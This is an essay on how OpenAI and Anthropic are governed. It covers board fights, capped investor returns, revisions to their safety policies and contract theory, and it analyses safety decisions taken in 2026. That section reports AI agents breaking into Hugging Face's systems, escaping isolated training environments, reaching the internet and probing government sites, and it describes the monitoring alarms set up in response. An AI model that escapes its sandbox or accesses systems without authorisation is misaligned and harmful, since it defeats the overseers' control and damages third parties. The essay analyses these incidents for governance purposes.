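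For now, Anthropic can afford to resist. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion, and it expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together, these would cover more than three years of payments at the coming year's rate. A three-month delay that cost $1.7 billion would barely reduce that sum. Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's case to argue in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth, which would make any one lender easier to replace.

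Computers are harder to replace than lenders. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who says that Anthropic has deliberately spread its computing across several suppliers, but who distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that already has power and permits. If data centres are scarce, a supplier with working machines has leverage even over a customer with plenty of cash. Anthropic still describes Amazon's cloud business as its main cloud provider and training partner. Zinner points out, however, that the existence of these contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

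### OpenAI's partners and both companies' staff

OpenAI depends less on Microsoft than it did in 2023. In the October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon days later. But OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Having more suppliers helps OpenAI survive the loss of one, but its larger spending commitments would make a few months of lower revenue harder to withstand.

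Guardians would have more freedom if the mission needed less computing power than the business. At the 2026 trial, a former employee acknowledged that commercial AI products required computing on this scale but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). A board that believed her could let a supplier leave and accept a smaller company. Many of its researchers might then leave too, since they need the same computing power.

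Employees' power at Anthropic has changed since the company listed its shares. Rijo notes that staff who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, but they lose only a vote as a result. The shares that matter financially now trade publicly, so a boardroom dispute can lower their price but can no longer cancel a single long-awaited sale, as it might have at OpenAI. Employees who can sell their shares can also afford to leave. Rajan and Zingales suggest using shares that vest later to hold a company together. This would give guardians some protection against a walkout, as long as the staff did not blame them for a falling share price.

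### Whether a better-prepared board could have won

OpenAI's directors worsened their own position. Sutskever had spent a year collecting evidence, yet the board's public statement included none of it. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from directors and called the affair "amateur city". The board also replaced its interim chief executive within two days. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reports that staff attacked this decision in their letter. If the directors had secured Murati's support and prepared an explanation for employees, the first 505 might not have signed, and others might not have followed.

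Formal rights also gave the directors something to bargain with in the settlement, although they lost the decision they cared about most. Nobody could reinstate Altman without their agreement, so three of them could hold out for more than a day against almost the entire staff. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Altman regained his own seat only in March 2024, after a law firm had reviewed the dismissal.

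Murati and Sutskever knew far more than most employees about the complaints against Altman, and both still signed, which suggests that a better explanation would not have been enough. But they signed after the walkout had begun to look likely, when saving the company may have mattered more to them than who ran it. Their signatures are therefore little evidence of what they would have done if the board had won over the staff on Friday.

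Messages from that weekend could help to settle the question. If early signatories wrote mainly about the lack of an explanation, a better-prepared board would have had a real chance. If they wrote about the share sale, or if people with more to gain from it signed first, better preparation would have changed less. The final count doesn't help to distinguish these cases, because all but 23 people signed. It would also help to know whether Microsoft ever suggested it might withhold computing power, since no explanation to the staff would have removed that threat.

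A second dismissal would be the most direct test, but a smaller order would also be informative. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, has testified that OpenAI delayed models at the committee's request without resistance. Staff and suppliers may accept a delay far more readily than the loss of a chief executive, because a delay threatens less of their income and gives them no leader to follow elsewhere. If they accepted a delay that cost billions of dollars, after the guardians had explained their reasons, the 2023 board's mistakes would look like the main cause of its defeat. A mass walkout over such a delay would support Weiss.

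## Whether safety commitments can be written to survive unforeseen costs

Guardians who order an expensive delay have to win over staff, suppliers and investors who are already losing money because of it. Their task would be easier if the company had promised the delay years earlier, in words that left little to argue about. It would then matter less who decides what the founding documents leave open. OpenAI and Anthropic have each made such promises and since dropped or rewritten some of them.

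### Rigid and flexible terms

*Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) gives a reason to expect that no wording will be ideal. In its model, a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to. If the contract allows several outcomes, each party feels entitled to the one it likes best, and a party that gets less retaliates by "shading", or doing only what a court could force it to do. For example, an aggrieved wedding caterer will still deliver the food, but she may skimp on the cake's ingredients or refuse to talk through a last-minute worry.

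Let uB and uS stand for what the buyer and the seller gain from the outcome they choose, and aB and aS for how far each falls short of the best outcome the contract allowed. Shading costs the other party a fraction θ of that shortfall, so the final payoffs are

UB = uB − θaS

US = uS − θaB

Suppose an item is worth 20 to the buyer and costs the seller 10 to make. If the contract allows any price from 10 to 20, the buyer feels entitled to pay 10 and the seller to receive 20. Whatever price they settle on, their shortfalls add up to 10. If θ is one half, shading then destroys 5 of the 10 they could have gained. With a fixed price of 15, neither feels shortchanged, so there is no shading and they keep the whole gain.

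But if the seller's cost rises to 16, she will refuse to sell at 15, and the two lose a trade worth 4. With an open price, they would still trade and would keep 2 after shading. The fixed price is therefore better on average only if the chance of the low cost is above 2/7 (about 29%).

Hart and Moore admit that they make strong assumptions about behaviour. Hart, Fehr and Zehnder (2011) tested the theory in an experiment and found significant shading under flexible contracts and much less under rigid ones. In the working-paper version, they add that people often chose rigid contracts even though these ruled out some trades.

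A published safety policy differs from these contracts because the public never negotiated it. Employees may still treat it as a reference point, particularly if they joined because of it. A safety researcher who feels cheated can respond by running only the tests the policy lists. A promise to withhold any model above a certain test score leaves little to dispute, but it will work badly if the test turns out to measure the wrong thing. Promising "appropriate" care avoids that problem because it applies whatever happens, but the sales team and the safety team can then both claim it supports them.

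### Five clauses

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the following five clauses between 2018 and 2025. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

| Clause | Trigger | Who judges whether it is met | Who can change the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | A safety-conscious project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does | OpenAI | OpenAI |
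| OpenAI's cap on investor returns | An investor's profit reaches a fixed limit | Anyone who can read the accounts | OpenAI and its investors, within charity law |
| The limit on Microsoft's rights | OpenAI achieves AGI | OpenAI alone, then also an expert panel | OpenAI and Microsoft together |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Its models outgrow its safeguards | Anthropic's managers | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trustees |
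| OpenAI's exception for rivals' releases | Another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | OpenAI |

### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

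To apply this promise, OpenAI itself must judge the rival's values, care and progress, and whether the rival is ahead. A manager who did not want to stop could sincerely doubt any of these judgments. An outside judge would do little better, since nobody can verify a two-year forecast about research.

The cost of keeping the promise has also grown. OpenAI was a nonprofit without outside shareholders when it wrote the Charter. It now has shareholders to satisfy and has promised its cloud suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. If OpenAI stopped competing, it would give up much of its value and still owe the money.

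The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, as California requires. But the new principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 leave out the promise to step aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. OpenAI explained there that society has to deal with each new level of AI capability as it arrives, and that the company is a much larger force than it used to be. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a shift in focus towards who benefits from automation and how the gains are shared.

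In *Their principles*, the critic caput replies that AGI "was the whole reason OpenAI existed" and counts two mentions of it in the new document, compared with twelve in the Charter. OpenAI's explanation supports releasing models gradually, but it does not address the danger that led to the promise, a race late in AGI development that left no time for precautions.

### The cap on investors' returns

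When OpenAI capped its investors' profits in 2019, anything above the limit was to go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the cap was meant to share the benefits of AI more widely and to give shareholders less reason to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous" for unlimited gain.

Weiss doubts that a cap achieves the second purpose, because many investors in AI startups want something other than a return on their shares. Deals involving corporate investors, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims. A corporate investor may want early access to the technology or a customer for its computing services, and a cap on the return from its shares limits neither. Microsoft could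 reach its cap at OpenAI and still earn more from cloud services with every new model.

Weiss also argues that a cap can make an investor oppose a useful safety feature. In his example, two people each own half of a company with an expected value of $100 million, and either can veto the feature. The feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, or to lower it to $90 million because of its cost. An owner without a cap expects her half to rise from $50 million to $52.5 million, so she agrees. Whether the other owner agrees depends on his cap.

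| Cap on the second owner's payout | Payout if the company is worth $90 million | Payout if it is worth $120 million | Change in his expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | −$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $45 million | $60 million | +$2.5 million |

An owner with the middle cap can only lose from the feature, so he will veto it unless he cares enough about its benefit to other people.

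The same arithmetic can also support a cap. Suppose that rushing out a model is equally likely to raise the company's value to $150 million or lower it to $70 million. The owner without a cap gains $5 million on average and supports the rush, while the owner with the $50 million cap loses $7.5 million on average and opposes it. A cap of this size discourages gambles, and a hasty launch is probably a bigger gamble than a safety feature. Weiss's point about corporate investors is therefore the stronger of the two.

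The cap had the clearest trigger of the five clauses, but it did not last. OpenAI had not anticipated how much capital it would need, or how unattractive a limit would become to investors. The earliest investors could earn at most about $100 billion in total, according to company documents described in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI removed the cap in the October 2025 restructuring, at about the time it would have begun to matter. Microsoft's stake alone was then worth about $135 billion.

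Altman had told employees that May that the cap made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong developers. Weiss recounts that critics had warned that the original restructuring plan, which also ended the nonprofit's control, "would eliminate most, if not all, of the governance safeguards". Altman's reason is a fair answer to the fear that one company would capture most of the world's wealth, but a poor answer to the fear of reckless launches, because more rivals make an early launch more tempting.

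### The limit on Microsoft's rights

OpenAI's 2019 agreement with Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology. The limit would have prevented OpenAI's largest investor from getting the most powerful systems. The two companies then spent years trying to agree on what would trigger the limit.

| Date | What counted as AGI, and who decided | What Microsoft would keep afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's Charter had a general definition | No commercial rights to AGI |
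| 2023 | Systems able to earn the earliest investors' maximum profits, about $100 billion | No commercial rights to AGI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | Rights to models and products through 2032, including those built after AGI |
| April 2026 | AGI no longer affects OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A non-exclusive licence through 2032, and a share of revenue through 2030 |

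The Charter's definition describes roughly the right thing but gives a court little to measure. The profit definition looks more precise, but it depended on another forecast, this time of what systems could earn. It was also unrelated to danger, since a popular, harmless product might earn $100 billion and a dangerous model that never left the laboratory would earn nothing.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could announce that it had reached AGI, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*. Microsoft therefore risked losing technology its own products relied on if OpenAI, which would gain from the announcement, chose to make it. The two companies reduced that risk by agreeing that an expert panel would verify any announcement. OpenAI also agreed then that Microsoft's rights would include models built after AGI, which removed most of the limit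 on those rights before any panel could meet.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* that its payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the clause is dead, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) interprets the phrase the same way.

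OpenAI justified the amendment by saying it "simplifies the partnership". OpenAI also gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider, while Amazon was planning to invest $50 billion. Microsoft gained certainty about its income. Both companies benefited, and the people the limit might have protected had no part in the talks.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

*Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 statement by Anthropic, called the company's commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If its models became too capable for the safeguards in place, Anthropic would stop training more powerful ones or delay their release. Anthropic (2023) aimed the policy at disasters that an AI model directly causes, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

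The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For instance, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need the stricter protections of ASL-3. Anthropic described the lower levels in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more. It has kept a public log of the policy's versions since then.

| Version | Took effect | Main change affecting the promise |
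|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic will pause if its models outgrow its safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A reasoned case that a model is below a threshold replaces tests fixed in advance |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and stops promising to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
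| 3.0 | February 2026 | Commitments that depend on rivals replace the general promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic makes clear that it may pause in other cases too |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The trustees can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Anthropic revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The threshold for automated AI research excludes cases where overall progress is not speeding up |

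Anthropic made some of the early changes to its policy when a rule proved awkward. After it finished one round of tests three days past its three-month deadline, the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. The company's reason was that frequent testing left less time to improve the tests. In the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, because it judged that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. Both changes may have been sensible corrections, but they show how easily a company can loosen a rule that only it can change.

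The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the results arrived.

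Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that no company could meet the highest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Firstpost reported that the company had told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and weak regulation were behind the change. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace.

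Critics and defenders disagree about what Anthropic originally promised. The employee who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always included a warning that key commitments might change if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replied in the LessWrong discussion that employees had spoken of revising the policy as they learned more, and that this is very different from making it depend on rivals. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

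The critics have the better argument about what readers could reasonably expect. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and that sentence included no condition about rivals. But Anthropic's defenders have a point about candour. The company could have kept the promise in name by defining ASL-4 so loosely that any model would pass, and it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's intent. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also prefer an honest policy to promises that a company will not keep, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse.

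Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delaying highly capable models in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its close rivals have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI has probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

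These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the situation that worried Anthropic enough to rewrite the policy. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" a pause. A company can delay a model without having promised to, as Anthropic did when it announced a six-week delay in November 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

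### OpenAI's exception for rivals' releases

OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy is its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from 2023, allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. An April 2025 revision lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall danger has changed and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to it. It must also announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer.

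This clause tries to allow for the disadvantage of being careful while others are not, which caused trouble for Anthropic's promise. There is some logic to this, because if anyone can already get dangerous instructions from one model, blocking them in a second prevents less harm.

But a second release can reach many more people, and it would remain available if the first developer withdrew its model. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the rival's safeguards were comparable while it was losing customers to that rival, although the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could still refuse the release. If every developer followed the same rule and stayed only slightly more protective than the least careful one, safeguards across the industry could fall almost to that developer's level.

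### Why the promises failed

Some of these clauses have a trigger that nobody can verify. OpenAI cannot prove that a rival is two years from AGI, and Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed a threshold in biology. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. A company can therefore keep a promise with an ambiguous trigger if it is willing to be cautious, but the ambiguity makes the promise hard for anyone else to enforce.

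Other clauses failed because of a cost that nobody had estimated. In 2023, Anthropic warned in the policy that its rivals might not follow its example, but it could not estimate how much a pause would cost if they didn't.

The most common weakness is that the company making the promise could change it alone. OpenAI's cap on returns suggests that this matters more than a vague trigger, because the cap was easy to apply and OpenAI still removed it. OpenAI did so, and Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, before either company had to keep its promise at great expense. Changing the limit on Microsoft's rights required Microsoft's agreement as well as OpenAI's, but Microsoft wanted the limit removed.

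### Better drafting

Hart and Moore predict that people will fix the terms on which their interests conflict most and leave the others open. An employment contract, for example, fixes the wage and lets the employer choose the tasks. The interests of safety and sales teams seldom conflict much over which test to use, but they do over whether to delay a launch or weaken a rule. This suggests letting engineers choose the tests but fixing the procedure for changing the policy. Outsiders can also check that procedure.

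Anthropic has moved partly in this direction. It has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and hire an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. But its board still only has to consult the trustees before approving a weaker policy, and the company can publish it on the day it takes effect.

A waiting period would make weakening a safety rule much less tempting. Suppose a developer's policy requires three more months of testing before a launch. The company could launch today if it could amend the policy today, but if a weaker rule takes effect only after three months, amending it saves no time and gives staff and trustees three months to object. The delay should apply only to changes that weaken safeguards, so that the company can respond to a new danger at once. Some rules are mistakes, and the company would have to follow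 those for a few months longer.

Requiring a second body's consent would protect a promise for longer than a waiting period would. Anthropic could give its trustees a veto over weaker rules, and lawmakers could give state officials a similar veto over changes to the guardians' powers. A body that would profit from the change offers little protection, as Microsoft's agreement to drop the AGI clause shows. Anthropic's trustees would not profit, but they would need enough expertise to tell a loophole from a technical correction.

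Outsiders can help judge whether an ambiguous trigger has been met. Anthropic's policy requires external reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It requires such a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or if the trustees ask for one. The board and trustees can consider the report without waiting for the reviewers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could see a test result before the company decided how to present it. Neither group can prevent the company from changing the rule being applied.

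Promises to wait only as long as rivals do could address the cost of pausing alone. Suppose two developers each have a model that needs three more months of work. If both wait, each earns 6, and if both launch now, each earns 4. If only one launches, it earns 8 and the other earns 1. Without promises, each earns more by launching, whether or not the other waits, so both launch and earn 4. If both have made a binding promise to wait as long as the other does, neither gains by launching first, because the other will launch at once. Each would then earn 6 by waiting and 4 by launching, so both wait.

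This works only if each company can see in time what the other is doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions about rivals apply. Evaluators embedded at every leading developer could supply some of that information. The example also assumes that neither company can amend its promise when the other is about to launch.

Legislation could bind Anthropic's rivals and take away the company's power to amend its commitments. Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and control the pace of the most advanced development. He describes Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, which the company hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, Anthropic can presumably revise them as freely as it revised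 its promise to pause.

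## How those in control have decided when safety was costly

A company that can rewrite its safety policy may still follow it, and may also accept losses that no policy requires. In 2026 OpenAI halted part of its training twice, and Anthropic fought the US government rather than drop its limits on military use. People who study control of AI developers disagree about what usually goes wrong in such decisions. Some expect guardians to use their power too little, some expect them to use it too much, and others worry that whoever is in control will make bad judgments despite good intentions.

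### Conflicting interests and poor judgment

Bad faith and bad judgment can produce the same decision, but they need different remedies. Goshen and Squire (2017), in *Principal Costs*, argue that corporate law scholars have concentrated for forty years on managers who neglect their duties or divert the company's money. Investors also cause losses when they take control. Either group can do so through disloyal conduct, which produces conflict costs, or through honest mistakes, which produce competence costs. Investors make mistakes, according to *Principal Costs*, because they lack expertise, information or talent. The best structure for a company is the one with the lowest total:

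control costs = investors' competence costs + investors' conflict costs + managers' competence costs + managers' conflict costs

Investors who leave decisions to expert managers avoid many mistakes of their own but give those managers more room to serve themselves. If investors keep the power to dismiss the managers, they limit that self-interest but can misuse the power. No structure eliminates both mistakes and self-interest among investors and managers alike, so Goshen and Squire would let each company choose its own.

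This advice is less convincing for an AI developer, because the theory covers losses to the company but not harm to strangers. The distinction is still useful once that harm is included. In the earlier example, the investors released a model with a grave hazard because they had a conflict of interest. The guardians gained nothing by delaying a model with a mild hazard, so their delay was a failure of judgment.

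Guardians with no financial stake in a company have fewer conflicts of interest. But many people who best understand advanced AI models work for a developer or own shares in one, so a rule that excludes them can also keep out expertise.

### Four decisions

The table sets out what is publicly known about four decisions from 2026.

| Decision | What was unforeseen | Known cost | Who had the legal right to decide | Who decided, and what guardians did |
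|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Its models attacked another company during a test | Two weeks of some training, and about 20% more computing for the work it monitors | OpenAI Group's board | Apparently executives; no known action by guardians |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | A model found a way out of its isolated environment | Eleven days, and one abandoned training run | OpenAI Group's board | Apparently executives; no known action by guardians |
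| Anthropic keeps its limits on military use | The government would accept no restrictions | Government business, of unknown value | Anthropic's board | Apparently executives; no known action by guardians |
| Anthropic restricts its Mythos models | How quickly AI would become good at hacking | Unknown | Anthropic's board | Apparently executives; the trustees' part is unclear |

### OpenAI's two training pauses

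OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting that work resume.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement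 learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI therefore kept a written commitment when doing so was inconvenient, which neither company's record on other promises would have led us to expect. It is harder to judge how much OpenAI gave up, because it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving an amount, and it went on selling its existing products. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, no more than five weeks after it announced the slowdown.

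The new monitoring may cost more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that customers will not pay for it. Computing was already scarce. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Some of the capacity used for monitoring could otherwise serve paying customers.

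That cost may also help explain the Hugging Face attack. Before July, OpenAI monitored the work it considered most dangerous but not every test in which its models used tools. Managers may have believed the unmonitored tests were safe, which would be a failure of judgment. Or they may have wanted to save computing power, which would be a conflict of interest. Better information would correct the mistaken judgment, but only guardians or penalties would deal with the conflict of interest. OpenAI's public explanation fits either account.

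The new procedures also change who can stop a training run. If the monitoring system detects a serious violation, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports this rule. It is a small-scale form of contingent control, with a trigger that is much easier to verify than a general danger to the public. No committee of part-time directors could react within 30 minutes, so guardians would have more influence by deciding in advance when staff must stop than by judging each alarm themselves.

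The next escape happened on 20 September, when an agent working on a search task got past its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned that training run and decided to start a new one with more safeguards.

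OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the second pause from 20 September to 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed training with internet access blocked. The company had also used its strongest models to attack its own defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet among the findings. The discovery of these weaknesses is evidence that the pause was more than a public relations exercise.

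OpenAI was also under strong public pressure. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the September pause only hours after disclosing that it was reviewing its agents' unexpected behaviour on federal government websites. State attorneys general had already told the company to suspend some of its tests. President Trump, by contrast, said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI's managers may well have paused because they were worried, but the pressure also gave them good reasons to be seen pausing.

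The two pauses together lasted about 25 days, a little over a quarter of the three-month delay in the example of the safety team and the customers. OpenAI promised in September to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it decided for itself when it had met that condition. Its August statement doesn't mention its board or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. Nothing public suggests that the committee ordered the pauses, though it may have discussed them in private.

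Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its own models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It found them after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and the two affected companies learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them, 北京商报 reports. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Its response was therefore closer to OpenAI's than its August statement implied.

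### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon put revenue at risk more directly. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The two sides were in effect arguing over residual control rights. Anthropic was willing to let the Pentagon decide most military uses but wanted to rule out two in advance. The Pentagon wanted to decide those as well.

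The courts have reached different conclusions about two parallel designations under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. If the ruling survives, a developer that keeps some control over how customers use its models could lose government work for that reason alone.

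In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the legal scholar Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School attribute Anthropic's refusal to its structure. They describe Anthropic as a company that exists mainly to carry out a social mission, under trustees who take no profit. In their view, OpenAI has become a company that earns money for a charity to spend. Its managers can defend a military contract as a way to fund the Foundation's work, which began with a $25 billion commitment to health programmes, disease research and protection against AI risks. Anthropic can't use that defence, because safe AI is supposed to be the purpose of its business.

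This is a plausible account of the incentives, but a single dispute cannot show that the structure caused the refusal. Anthropic's founders ran the company and apparently shared its safety aims, so they could have made the same choice without a trust. Eldar and Ørberg also note that OpenAI claimed to pursue beneficial AI in its own talks with the Pentagon over safety constraints. They infer from the dispute that Anthropic's stockholders would use their override only in extreme circumstances. But the founders probably had enough votes to block an override, so outside investors may have stayed quiet because they could not win.

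Like the boycott at Ben & Jerry's, the refusal put a principle ahead of sales and led to retaliation. But the directors who chose the boycott left most of the cost to Unilever, whereas the people running Anthropic owned shares in it and would bear part of the loss themselves. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that loss, though it did not stop Anthropic from listing its shares in November.

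It is also unclear how much the refusal protected the public. If the Pentagon can buy a similar model from a rival on looser terms, Anthropic's limits mainly change which company supplies the Pentagon. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept losses to keep a commitment they believe in, but much weaker evidence that keeping it made anyone safer.

### Restricted releases and models kept inside

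Anthropic has also held back models it could have sold more widely. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only a limited release, and in June 2026 it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the June release. A restricted launch loses customers but can also advertise how powerful a model is, so it is a weaker test of a company's priorities than a long delay that earns no publicity.

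By November some employees thought restricted launches would no longer be enough. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be made safe enough for the public. Some of those interviewed think the problem has a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared they would choose profit.

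These witnesses deserve some weight. In Goshen and Squire's terms, they have expertise, because they know the models well, and many probably have a financial interest in the opposite conclusion, since their shares would lose value if the companies stopped releasing products. But they spoke anonymously, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. We can also infer little from their number about how many of their thousands of colleagues agree.

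One proposal is to keep the strongest models for internal use. The developer would lose sales but could keep using the models for its own research, including research on better models. This would not remove the danger. Unreleased models attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company could appear cautious by not releasing a model and still expose the public to much of the risk.

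There is also a gap in the guardians' powers over internal use. The OpenAI Foundation's committee can stop a release, but it is unclear whether it could order the company to stop training a model or using it internally. If the company only uses a model internally, the committee might never receive a launch proposal to review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes an earlier review, requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Guardians could insist on seeing that documentation too.

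An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and cited a recent model whose early training it had delayed to improve security. In these replies, both companies recognised the problem, but neither committed to a particular delay.

### Appointments, vacancies and vetoes

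Guardians rarely face a decision as dramatic as stopping a launch, so their routine work gives more evidence of how actively they use their powers. This is particularly true at Anthropic, where the trust's main power is choosing directors.

In early October 2026, almost two years after the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, one of the trust's seats was empty. The chief executive could therefore have broken a tie in management's favour. The trustees may have had good reasons to wait, since a poor director could do more harm than an empty seat. But trustees who expected a serious dispute with management would have wanted to fill the seat quickly.

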